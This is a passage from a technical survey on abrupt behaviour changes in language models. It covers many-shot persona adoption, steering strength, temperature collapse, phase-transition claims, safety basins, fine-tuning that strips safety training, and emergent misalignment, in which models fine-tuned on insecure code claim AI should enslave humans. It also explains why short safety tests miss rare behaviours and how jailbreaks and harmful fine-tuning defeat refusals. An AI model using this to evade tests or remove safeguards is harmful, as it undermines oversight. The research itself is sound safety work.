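Each extra example adds less to the log odds than the one before, but the first 16 examples raise p by 0.12 and the next 16 raise it by 0.30, because σ is steepest near p = 0.5. Under greedy decoding, the model switches abruptly, giving its usual answer with up to 35 examples and the persona's answer with 37 or more.

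Steering worth +2 moves the midpoint from 36 examples to 16, and steering worth −2 moves it to 64. In this formula, steering against a behaviour raises the threshold but never removes it. The effect of steering also depends on how many examples the prompt contains. The same +2 raises p by less than 0.02 with no examples and by 0.38 with 16, so an operator who tried it only on short prompts would conclude it does very little.

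Short safety tests have the same problem. With no examples, the model in the table gives the persona's answer about once in 400 attempts, so a test of 100 short prompts would miss it 78% of the time.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of 1,000 questions. Three sets concerned psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two concerned the views that morality is empty and that life has no meaning. Prompts contained up to 128 examples. The researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences of examples at each combination of prompt length and steering strength.

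They fitted the formula on some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five sets, and the correlation for the midpoint was 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B had overall correlations of 0.98 and 0.97, although Qwen's midpoint correlation was lower, at 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B also had a correlation of 0.98, and took on the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

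The held-out test was easier than these figures suggest, because it used new steering strengths but the same prompt lengths as the fit. It shows that the formula can fill gaps between steering strengths, but not that it can predict behaviour on long prompts from results on short ones. A high overall correlation is also easier to reach when many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages, the formula may not describe behaviour on any single prompt. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that, near the strength at which steering starts to take effect, first attempts at a response tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. A smooth average curve may therefore combine many abrupt changes that occur at different points.

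### When steering is too strong

The formula holds only up to a certain steering strength, which differed between the question sets. Beyond that, Llama's answers drifted towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even after a long series of examples. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found a similar limit across 50 behaviours, with the intended trait becoming stronger and then weaker as steering increased.

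*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains part of this mathematically. In its simplified model, steering changes each token's logit at its own constant rate. Suppose that "fine", "happy" and "overjoyed" start with logits of 0, −2 and −6, and that each unit of steering towards happiness adds 0, 1 and 2 to them.

| Steering strength | "happy" | "overjoyed" | Either happy word |
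|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

As steering strength increases, the probability of the concept rises along an S-shaped curve, but the probability of "happy" peaks and then declines as "overjoyed" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens rise and fall in this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it. A middle range of strengths can therefore be useful, because the concept is already likely and the model's wording still varies. Above that range, the model repeats a few extreme words.

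The peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts, so no single strength is best for every prompt. The proofs assume that each token belongs to exactly one concept and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Neither assumption is true of real language models, but experiments on eleven models matched the predicted shapes.

### Temperature and the breakdown of text

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, and a vocabulary contains a great many of them. Suppose that one sensible token leads each of K others by the same margin m. Its probability is

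p = 1 / (1 + K exp(−m/T))

which falls to 0.5 at T = m / ln K. The table shows the result for a margin of 15.

| Temperature | p with 100,000 rivals | p with 2 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9999 | above 0.998 |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | above 0.998 |
| 1.3 | 0.51 | above 0.998 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | above 0.998 |
| 2.0 | 0.02 | above 0.998 |

Each rival remains very unlikely, but within a narrow range of temperatures their combined probability overtakes that of the sensible token. Real rivals don't all have the same logit, and the margin changes from token to token, so the breakdown point should vary with the prompt. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses this variation to help measure how firmly a model stores a fact, by including the temperature at which the model loses confidence in the answer.

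La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. When the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy and the other seven lost at most 10. The six fragile models lost accuracy because more of their responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, while their share of wrong answers did not rise.

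Post-training can move the breakdown point. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes lost 19 points and Llama 38. Response length probably matters too. On school arithmetic, where responses were about half as long, only two of the thirteen models lost more than 12 points. Each test used 50 questions, so the exact losses are uncertain, but Llama-3.2-3B's collapse was almost the same size when La Rosa ran the model with different software.

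Judging by the second column of the table, one remedy is to remove most of the rivals before drawing a token. Several decoding rules do this. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit.

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, compared rules for removing unlikely tokens on 29 open models with 1 to 122 billion parameters. Most software applies the temperature before removing tokens. With that order, top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%, kept a median of 2 tokens in long stories at a temperature of 1 and about 90,000 at a temperature of 2. The higher temperature flattens the distribution, so reaching 90% takes most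 of the vocabulary. Top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest, kept a median of 1 at both temperatures. Temperature divides the standard deviation and the gaps between logits by the same number, so it cannot change which tokens top-nσ keeps.

At a temperature of 1, coding agents using different sampling rules fixed similar numbers of software faults. At a temperature of 2, three Qwen3.5 models each fixed between 46 and 62 of 100 faults with top-nσ and none with top-p. Three other rules stopped collapsing when Roush and colleagues removed tokens before applying the temperature. The temperature at which a model breaks down therefore depends on its decoding method as well as the model itself, and changing the order of these two steps can change that temperature.

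Very low temperatures can cause a different failure, in which the model repeats itself endlessly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often responses ran past the maximum length. With prompts of 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, nearly every affected model failed most often at temperature 0 and least often at 1. With 32,000 tokens, the effect was negligible. Greedy decoding can therefore be safe for short documents but risky for long ones.

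### Whether these are phase transitions

Researchers often call such changes phase transitions, by analogy with boiling water or a magnet that loses its magnetism when heated. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the two kinds that physicists recognise. In a first-order transition, a quantity describing the system's state changes abruptly, while in a continuous transition it changes without a jump but its fluctuations grow without limit. Strictly, both require an infinitely large system. A change that stays smooth however large the system becomes is called a crossover.

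A crossover can look as steep as a transition at any one size, so researchers compare several sizes. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), which concerns sudden improvement during training, describes the test. As size increases, the peak in the fluctuations levels off at a crossover but keeps growing at a transition. For generated text, "size" usually means length.

By this standard, the log-odds formula describes a crossover, although Bigelow and colleagues speak of phases and a phase boundary. The function σ is smooth everywhere, and nothing in the formula makes it steeper as a system grows. The formula for one token against many alternatives is also smooth at every temperature above zero.

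The evidence on temperature is harder to interpret. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, measured how quickly the probabilities of ten-token continuations changed with temperature. For one prompt, the probabilities from the small model Pythia-70M changed fastest at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Other prompts gave rapid changes near 1, far below 1, or both. The higher-temperature change also appeared in a program that drew each word independently according to its overall frequency, so Arnold and colleagues thought "crossover" a better term for it than "phase transition".

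In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2026), Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima give stronger evidence of a sharp change with temperature, building on work they first published in 2024. They had Pythia-160M generate text without a prompt, labelled each word with its part of speech, and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts a proper noun later in the text. At a temperature of 0.4, this correlation levelled off at a positive value as the distance between the two positions grew. At 1, it declined slowly, as a power of the distance, and at 1.6 it declined faster.

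As the text got longer, the total correlation grew in proportion to its length at temperatures below about 1, but levelled off at higher temperatures. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and small models trained on five other languages showed the same pattern. The text was repetitive below the change and incomprehensible above it.

Larger models also change over a narrow range of temperatures. In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) had Qwen2.5 models continue extracts from Wikipedia. The text turned to nonsense at a temperature of about 1.2 in every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a sharp peak in fluctuations in Qwen3 models across a similar range of sizes. They describe it as closely resembling a continuous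 phase transition, but caution that physicists developed the theory of such transitions for systems in equilibrium, and a model writing one token after another is not in equilibrium.

One common argument for a transition has since become weaker. The argument is that correlations in ordinary language decline as a power of distance, as they do at a continuous transition. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, tested whether this pattern requires a special temperature. They built an artificial language of 16 symbols in which every text branches like a family tree, and calculated the exact probabilities for each next symbol. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested, and the steepness of the decline changed smoothly with temperature.

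The power law comes from the shape of the tree. Correlation shrinks by a constant factor q with each step along the branches, and two symbols r places apart are about 2 log₂ r steps apart. The correlation is therefore q^(2 log₂ r), which equals r^(2 log₂ q), a power of r. So a power law alone is poor evidence of a transition.

That result doesn't undermine the comparison of text lengths by Nakaishi and colleagues, which doesn't rely on the power law. It also doesn't apply to every kind of language. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) found signs of a genuine transition in an artificial grammar whose rules depend on neighbouring symbols, using systems of 16 to 4,096 symbols. The temperature in that study was a parameter of the grammar, not a decoding setting.

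A sharp change with temperature cannot be a true mathematical singularity in a real model that has a fixed context window, drops its oldest tokens as it writes, and gives every token some probability, however small. Such a model can get from any context to any other, so even a repetitive loop eventually ends. Standard results on finite Markov chains then imply that its average behaviour over an endless text varies smoothly with temperature. A true singularity would require the window, as well as the text, to grow without limit. The physics of phase transitions can still be useful here, as it is for real magnets, which also have a finite number of atoms. But measurements on texts that fit inside the window can show only that the change is steep and depends on text length.

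### Jumps that come from the score

A pass-or-fail score can make a gradual change look like a jump. Arnold and colleagues repeat this objection from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). For example, a task of 50 independent steps might count as a success only if every step is right.

| Steps right | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
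| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Recording only completed tasks can show a dramatic jump where recording individual steps shows a modest improvement. Both scores are valid, but users care about completed tasks when one bad step ruins the result. The coding agents' collapse is partly an effect of scoring whole tasks, because a single malformed command can end an attempt. Counting malformed commands at intermediate temperatures would show errors becoming more frequent before the success rate collapsed.

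The same kind of score can also hide an approaching change. In the persona example, greedy decoding shows no change until the log odds reach 0.

### Predicting a threshold from below

If the underlying change is smooth, measurements from below a threshold can help to locate it. A first-order jump may give no such warning. But the forecaster has to know the form of the curve. In the persona example, the log odds follow a straight line when plotted against √N, and extending a line through any two points gives the correct midpoint of 36. Someone who wrongly assumed a straight line in N would get these answers:

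| Measurements at | Predicted midpoint |
|---|---|
| 0 and 4 examples | 12 |
| 4 and 9 examples | 24 |
| 9 and 16 examples | 30 |
| 16 and 25 examples | 34 |

Even the wrong form works tolerably well close to the threshold. Measuring close to the threshold also reduces the effect of measurement error. Suppose the forecaster uses the right form and knows that the log odds start at −6, but measures a later point 0.2 too low. An error at 4 examples moves the predicted midpoint to 44, while the same error at 16 examples moves it only to 40.

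Such forecasts are much easier with access to the logits, because log odds of −6 can then be calculated from a single run. Someone who sees only the answers would need thousands of runs to estimate them well, since the behaviour appears about once in 400. At 16 examples it appears about once in eight, so a few hundred runs would be enough, but by then the behaviour is no longer rare.

Bigelow and colleagues did not test forecasts from short prompts alone, and their examples were unusually tidy because every one pointed the same way. Ordinary text mixes strong evidence, weak evidence and reversals. In the later *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model after each sentence of a story how happy or sad the story was. The ratings for one story turned sad when the hero fell into a hole and happy again after a rescue, so counting sentences would not have predicted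 when they changed. The researchers could predict the ratings from the model's hidden states, but they note that the way evidence builds up is hard to model directly because it varies so much between texts.

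## Stable regions in a model's weights, and what fine-tuning does to them

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike prompts, temperature and steering. It continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a style. Companies do this routinely, and often the model's other behaviour hardly changes, but ten harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training.

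### Basins

Training searches for weights with a low loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. If a model had only two weights, one could draw its loss as a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. Real models have billions of weights, so researchers vary the trained weights along one or two directions and plot how the loss changes. They can also plot other quantities, such as the share of harmful requests the model obeys. A basin is a region of weights within which the plotted quantity hardly changes.

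Peng, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating the Safety Landscape*, 2024) found such a region for safety, which they called the "safety basin". They picked a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and added a fraction of it to the model's weights. They gave each altered model 80 harmful requests and searched its replies for standard refusal phrases.

All four models tested, versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna with 7 or 8 billion parameters, kept refusing harmful requests after small changes to their weights. When the changes passed a certain size, the models abruptly stopped refusing, although they still wrote fluent text. Their scores on maths, history and policy questions declined gradually, beginning with small changes.

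The edge may look sharper than it is, because greedy decoding and a pass-or-fail score can hide a gradual weakening.

Fine-tuning can move a model past the edge of its basin. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 85% of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2%, and Vicuna complied with 89%, up from 2.5%. When Peng and colleagues trained the models on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, the rates were 0.2% and 1.3%. They plotted Llama-2's weights and found that the mixture had kept the model inside its basin.

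They also propose a score, VISAGE, that averages a model's safety over random changes of up to half the size of its weights. The four original models all obeyed fewer than 3% of harmful requests, so an ordinary test hardly separated them, but their basins differed in width and depth. Llama-2 had a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna and remained slightly safer after the same harmful training. This is weak evidence that VISAGE can predict how well safety survives fine-tuning, because a useless score would rank two models correctly half the time, and the training badly damaged the safety of both.

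### Random directions and steep ones

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, looked for basins in other abilities in models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded that pre-training creates a wide basin for basic language ability, and that later fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for maths, coding and safety. A model can therefore lose a specialised ability and still write good English. Their conclusion conflicts with that of Peng and colleagues, who saw scores on knowledge tests decline gradually and took this as evidence that only safety has basins. The two groups used different models and tests, either of which could explain the disagreement. A later version of the paper, *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, adds that larger models tolerate random changes to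 their weights better.

Chen and colleagues also searched for the direction in which performance falls fastest. Performance fell steeply in that direction even when it stayed flat in random directions.

Simple geometry explains how both can be true. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and only 1,000 independent directions are steep. A random change spreads evenly over all directions, so on average only one seven-millionth of its squared length lies in the steep ones. To move the model equally far in the steep directions, a random change must be about 2,600 times as long as one made only in those directions. Testing more random directions hardly helps, because nearly all of them lie almost entirely outside the steep ones.

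*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in the weights of Llama-2-7B. The alignment direction is the difference between the weights of the safety-trained chat model and those of a model without that training. The harmful direction is the one in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights. The chat model stayed safe when its weights were moved far along the alignment direction but became unsafe after a small move along the harmful one, so Yang and colleagues call the safe region a "narrow safety basin".

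AsFT penalises any weight change at right angles to the alignment direction. In tests on training sets in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful, models fine-tuned with AsFT gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of malicious requests on average, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods did about equally well on the intended task.

AsFT seems to work, but the explanation is doubtful. Yang and colleagues argue that leaving the alignment direction is dangerous, noting that the harmful direction is nearly perpendicular to it (cosine 0.0006). But random directions are also nearly perpendicular to it (cosine 0.008), and Peng and colleagues found random directions fairly safe. The dangerous directions must therefore be a small subset of the perpendicular ones. AsFT may help partly because it penalises movement in nearly every direction, which keeps the weights close to where they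 started.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how training on harmless data can move the weights in steep directions, even though those directions are so rare. Training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights at right angles to the steep safety directions. But the slope of the task's own loss changes as the weights move, and this can bend their path towards the steep directions. If the weights accelerate steadily in those directions, the distance they travel there grows with the square of training time t. The damage to safety grows with the square of that distance, and so with t⁴. This means that only a sixteenth of a given amount of damage has appeared after half the time needed to cause it.

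This smooth curve would look like a sudden failure. The proof covers only early training, and it assumes that the model starts out ideally trained for safety and that the path bends the wrong way. The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only under those assumptions.

Their experiments, on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, tested other parts of the theory. They found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity of the models' safe replies. They used only 100 replies, however, so if each contributes one gradient, the calculation cannot find more than 100 sensitive directions. They also scored how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. When fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, the score separated most of the harmful training sets from the harmless ones. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the score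 showed no clear relationship with harm. The score can be calculated only after fine-tuning, because it depends on the change in weights.

### A bound that holds in every direction

Random tests can miss a steep direction, but Chen and colleagues prove a bound that covers all of them. It uses Gaussian smoothing, which means averaging over normally distributed noise. (The same reasoning works for noise in the inputs.) Give each set of weights a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. Add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, many times over, and call the average score p. Now move the original weights a distance d in any direction and repeat the process. The new average is at least

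Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

To derive this, imagine an opponent who arranges the good and bad weights so that the move does as much harm as possible while the first average stays at p. The move makes some noisy models more likely and others less likely. If δ is the move and u is a noisy model's displacement from the original weights, its probability density is multiplied by

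exp(u·δ/σ² − d²/2σ²)

This factor grows with u·δ, so models further in the direction of the move gain more. The opponent therefore puts every bad model ahead of a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and every good model behind it.

Only position along the direction of the move now matters, and the noise in that direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the noise falls on the good side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the centre. The move brings the centre d closer to the boundary, leaving a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) − d. Dividing by σ and applying Φ gives the bound.

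| Distance moved | Floor if p = 0.99 | Floor if p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| σ/2 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| σ | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 2σ | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 3σ | 0.25 | 0.04 |

These distances are much shorter than they look, because the noise σ applies to each weight separately, while d is the length of the whole change across all the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003. Noise of that size in 7 billion weights has a total length of about 250, but with p = 0.99 the floor drops to 0.63 after a weight change of length d = 0.006.

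Fine-tuning moves the weights much further than that. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, changes each weight by about the learning rate in its first step. With a learning rate of 0.00001, that step has a total length of about 0.8, roughly 140 times the 0.006. The bound is correct, but at this noise level it gives no useful guarantee about fine-tuning all the weights, even for one step.

The bound also concerns the average over noisy models, while a company normally deploys one model without noise, which can behave differently. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, on Llama-2. Four worked on the original weights, but some slightly altered copies were much safer. Vicuna showed the same pattern. An operator could make the bound apply by adding fresh noise for every request. Peng and colleagues mention this as a simple defence against jailbreaks,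 but note that an attacker could design prompts that work on many noisy copies at once.

### From weights to inputs

A model in a wide basin may also tolerate changes to its inputs. Chen and colleagues relate changes in the weights to changes in the inputs through a short calculation on the network's first layer.

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If the input changes by δ, the output changes by Wδ. The following change to the weights has the same effect:

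ΔW = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

Multiplying ΔW by x gives Wδ, because xᵀx equals ‖x‖². So if the model would still answer x correctly after its weights change by ΔW, it will also answer x + δ correctly with its original weights.

But the two changes match only at x. For another input x′, the new weights change the output by Wδ × (xᵀx′)/‖x‖², which depends on how much x′ resembles x. Suppose W leaves every input unchanged, x is (2, 0) and δ is (0, 1).

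| Input | Output after the input change | Output after the weight change |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, 3) |

To conclude anything about a prompt, one therefore needs to know how weight changes affect the answer to that prompt. A basin measured on 80 other prompts doesn't show this. A test with random noise doesn't either, because the noise will almost never resemble ΔW, which is built around a single input. In a real language model, ΔW also doesn't reproduce all of an input change, because each layer adds its input back to its output and part of the change bypasses the matrix.

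Peng and colleagues' results show that a basin can depend heavily on the prompt. An early version of Mistral-7B had a VISAGE score of 74 with its default system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), 21 with no system prompt, and 86 with Llama-2's system prompt. The model's weights were the same each time.

### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning can also produce models that do equally well on the training task but behave differently elsewhere. In the best-known case, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. Afterwards the models sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to coding, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. This spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behaviour is known as emergent misalignment.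 *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and did not occur after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

A model could fit the same training data by learning only to write insecure code. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared narrow solutions like this one with broad ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the broad solution was more stable and had a lower loss, which would help explain why training tends to find it.

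Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training towards a different solution by raising and lowering the learning rate in several patterns while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. No run was meaningfully better aligned than another with a similar or higher training loss. A better solution may still exist, but they didn't find it by changing the learning rate.

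Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, were significantly less aligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both random seeds tested. Three others were significantly less aligned with only one seed. The seed can therefore change whether a model shows a significant effect, although a borderline effect will also be significant in some runs and not in others.

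By contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the effect is robust across model families, sizes and training methods. Differences in training data probably explain much of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became significantly misaligned. This result is less surprising than the one from code, because medical advice is closer to their test questions, some of which concern human safety.

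The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study reported a rate of 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because their answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test of eight harmful behaviours and applied it to eight open models and 13 training sets. Models with the same overall rate on the original eight questions could differ greatly in what they did wrong. An operator therefore cannot predict from a single score whether to expect, say, deception or dangerous advice.

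The tests that define a safety basin may also miss emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model then gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. A map of refusals could therefore show such a model safely inside its basin. This may not hold for every model, since Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice made their two small models much more willing to obey harmful requests.

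### How suddenly the change happens

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that the misalignment appears in a sharp transition. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner's team showed the effect with the smallest kind of LoRA, a rank-1 adapter, whose learned change to a matrix lies along a single direction. This makes the path of training easy to follow.

One measure of how sharply training changes direction is the cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t), where v(t) is the adapter's list of weights at step t. The cosine is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have reversed direction. A sudden peak therefore marks a sharp turn, and Turner and colleagues linked such a turn to the start of misalignment.

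Rao and colleagues looked for the same turn while fine-tuning alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The measure peaked around step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment didn't rise at the same time. The later phases had no comparable single peak. Instead, the measure went up and down whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This is evidence against the turn as a general warning sign, but it isn't decisive. Rao and colleagues tested one model and mainly one type of advice. They also appear to compare the turning of a rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a separate run that used a rank-32 adapter and a different learning rate, so there is no reason to expect the two changes to occur at the same step.

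Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment, and the "mirage" in their paper's title refers more to the recovery from it. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky examples no longer affected it much. Then they noticed that the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again when they retrained it on risky advice, so its apparent resistance had come from the difference in length.

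Schreiber and Goldstein also describe a late, sharp change in alignment. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 training steps, then widened quickly. By step 8, the model had learned 93% of the coding task. Across the seven runs with significant misalignment, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared retained 93% of the task on average. In five of the seven, an operator could have avoided the misalignment by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the task.

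"Without it" here means the gap was not yet statistically significant. A slow rise would go undetected until it was large enough, so the onset may be earlier and more gradual than it appears. Stopping early also failed with medical advice, where misalignment appeared long before the models had learned 90% of the task. Customers cannot access GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

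Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues plotted alignment against training loss instead of training steps, and in most cases found a gradual decline as the loss fell. Both descriptions could fit the same run, because if the loss drops within a few steps, a change that is gradual against loss will look abrupt against steps. The loss can also keep falling after a model's score on the task has levelled off, so misalignment could follow the loss closely and still seem to appear after the model has learned the task. Neither result shows a phase transition in the physicists' sense, which would require evidence of how the change sharpens as the system grows.

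The change in alignment may also be a small part of the overall shift in a model's behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided this shift into components such as style, persona and alignment. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the shift and was the last to deteriorate. Someone who monitored only the total change in a model's outputs during fine-tuning would therefore be tracking mostly style and persona, and could wrongly conclude that the risk had passed once those stopped changing.

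## What models do with inputs far from their training data

A model will receive inputs unlike anything in its training data, even if its weights never change. Nobody can test all of these inputs in advance, so we have to predict its behaviour from general tendencies of neural networks. Research on image classifiers and other small networks, mostly from before today's language models, found two seemingly opposite tendencies. As inputs get stranger, a network may become more confident, or it may drift towards the same cautious guess for all of them.

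### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The graph of one unit is two straight lines joined at a bend, and the graph of a whole network is made of a finite number of straight pieces. An input that keeps moving in one direction therefore eventually passes the last bend, and after that every output changes at a constant rate.

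Suppose that, beyond the last bend, a classifier's logits at distance t are 0.5t + 1 for "cat" and 0.2t + 2 for "dog". The gap between them is 0.3t − 1, and the margin formula converts this gap into a probability.

| Distance | Gap between logits | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 50 | 14 | 0.999999 |

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence approaches 1 as inputs move farther from the training data in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have logits that change at the same rate. Raising the temperature to a fixed value doesn't prevent this, because the gap between logits still grows without limit after division by a constant. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images,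 because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixels have a maximum brightness.

A ReLU network's predictions can become nearly straight lines very close to the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. Extrapolating in a straight line is appropriate if the true relationship is also linear. Xu and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer networks learn a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough training data covering every direction.

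Continuing in a straight line gives wrong answers when the true function is curved. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that has learned x² between −3 and 3. At x = 3 its slope is about 6, and beyond that point it continues along the line 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it predicts 27 instead of 36. GELU, a smoother unit common in language models, has the same problem. One GELU network returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. Someone who knew the slope at the edge of the training data could have roughly predicted these wrong answers.

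### Falling back on a constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found the opposite tendency. They compared networks' predictions with the best constant guess, the prediction that minimises average training error without using the input. For a classifier, this is how often each class occurs in the training data. For a network that predicts a number and minimises squared error, it is the average of the training answers.

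The unfamiliarity of a test set was measured with a separate, simple classifier trained to tell it apart from the training data. The score is the average probability the classifier assigns to test examples coming from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier can always tell them apart. The score can mislead, because a test set containing only one kind of training example would be easy to recognise but not hard for the network.

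Kang and colleagues used eight training datasets, including photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. The test sets differed from the training data in noise, blur, artistic style or the country where the pictures came from. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved closer to the best constant guess. Only one dataset was text, a collection of Amazon reviews, and its unfamiliar test set contained only reviews that the model had misclassified. Models are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would probably have moved the predictions towards the constant guess.

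Further experiments on image classifiers suggest how this happens:

1. Familiar inputs produce hidden states that line up with the directions that the next layer's weights amplify most.
2. Unfamiliar inputs line up with these directions less well, so the signal from the input shrinks, especially in the later layers.
3. The biases, which are the same for every input, then dominate the output. When the researchers replaced the signal at a late layer with zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

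For example, suppose a layer with two inputs, a and b, calculates 3a + 0.1b + 0.5. The familiar inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give 3.5 and −2.5. The unfamiliar input (0, 1) has the same length but gives 0.6, which is close to the bias of 0.5, also the average of the two familiar outputs.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. They altered pictures of handwritten digits adversarially, choosing each change to increase the classifier's error. The altered pictures were less like the training data than the originals, but they produced larger internal signals and predictions further from the constant guess. When networks estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant guess, but adding speckles moved them away from it, towards older ages. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

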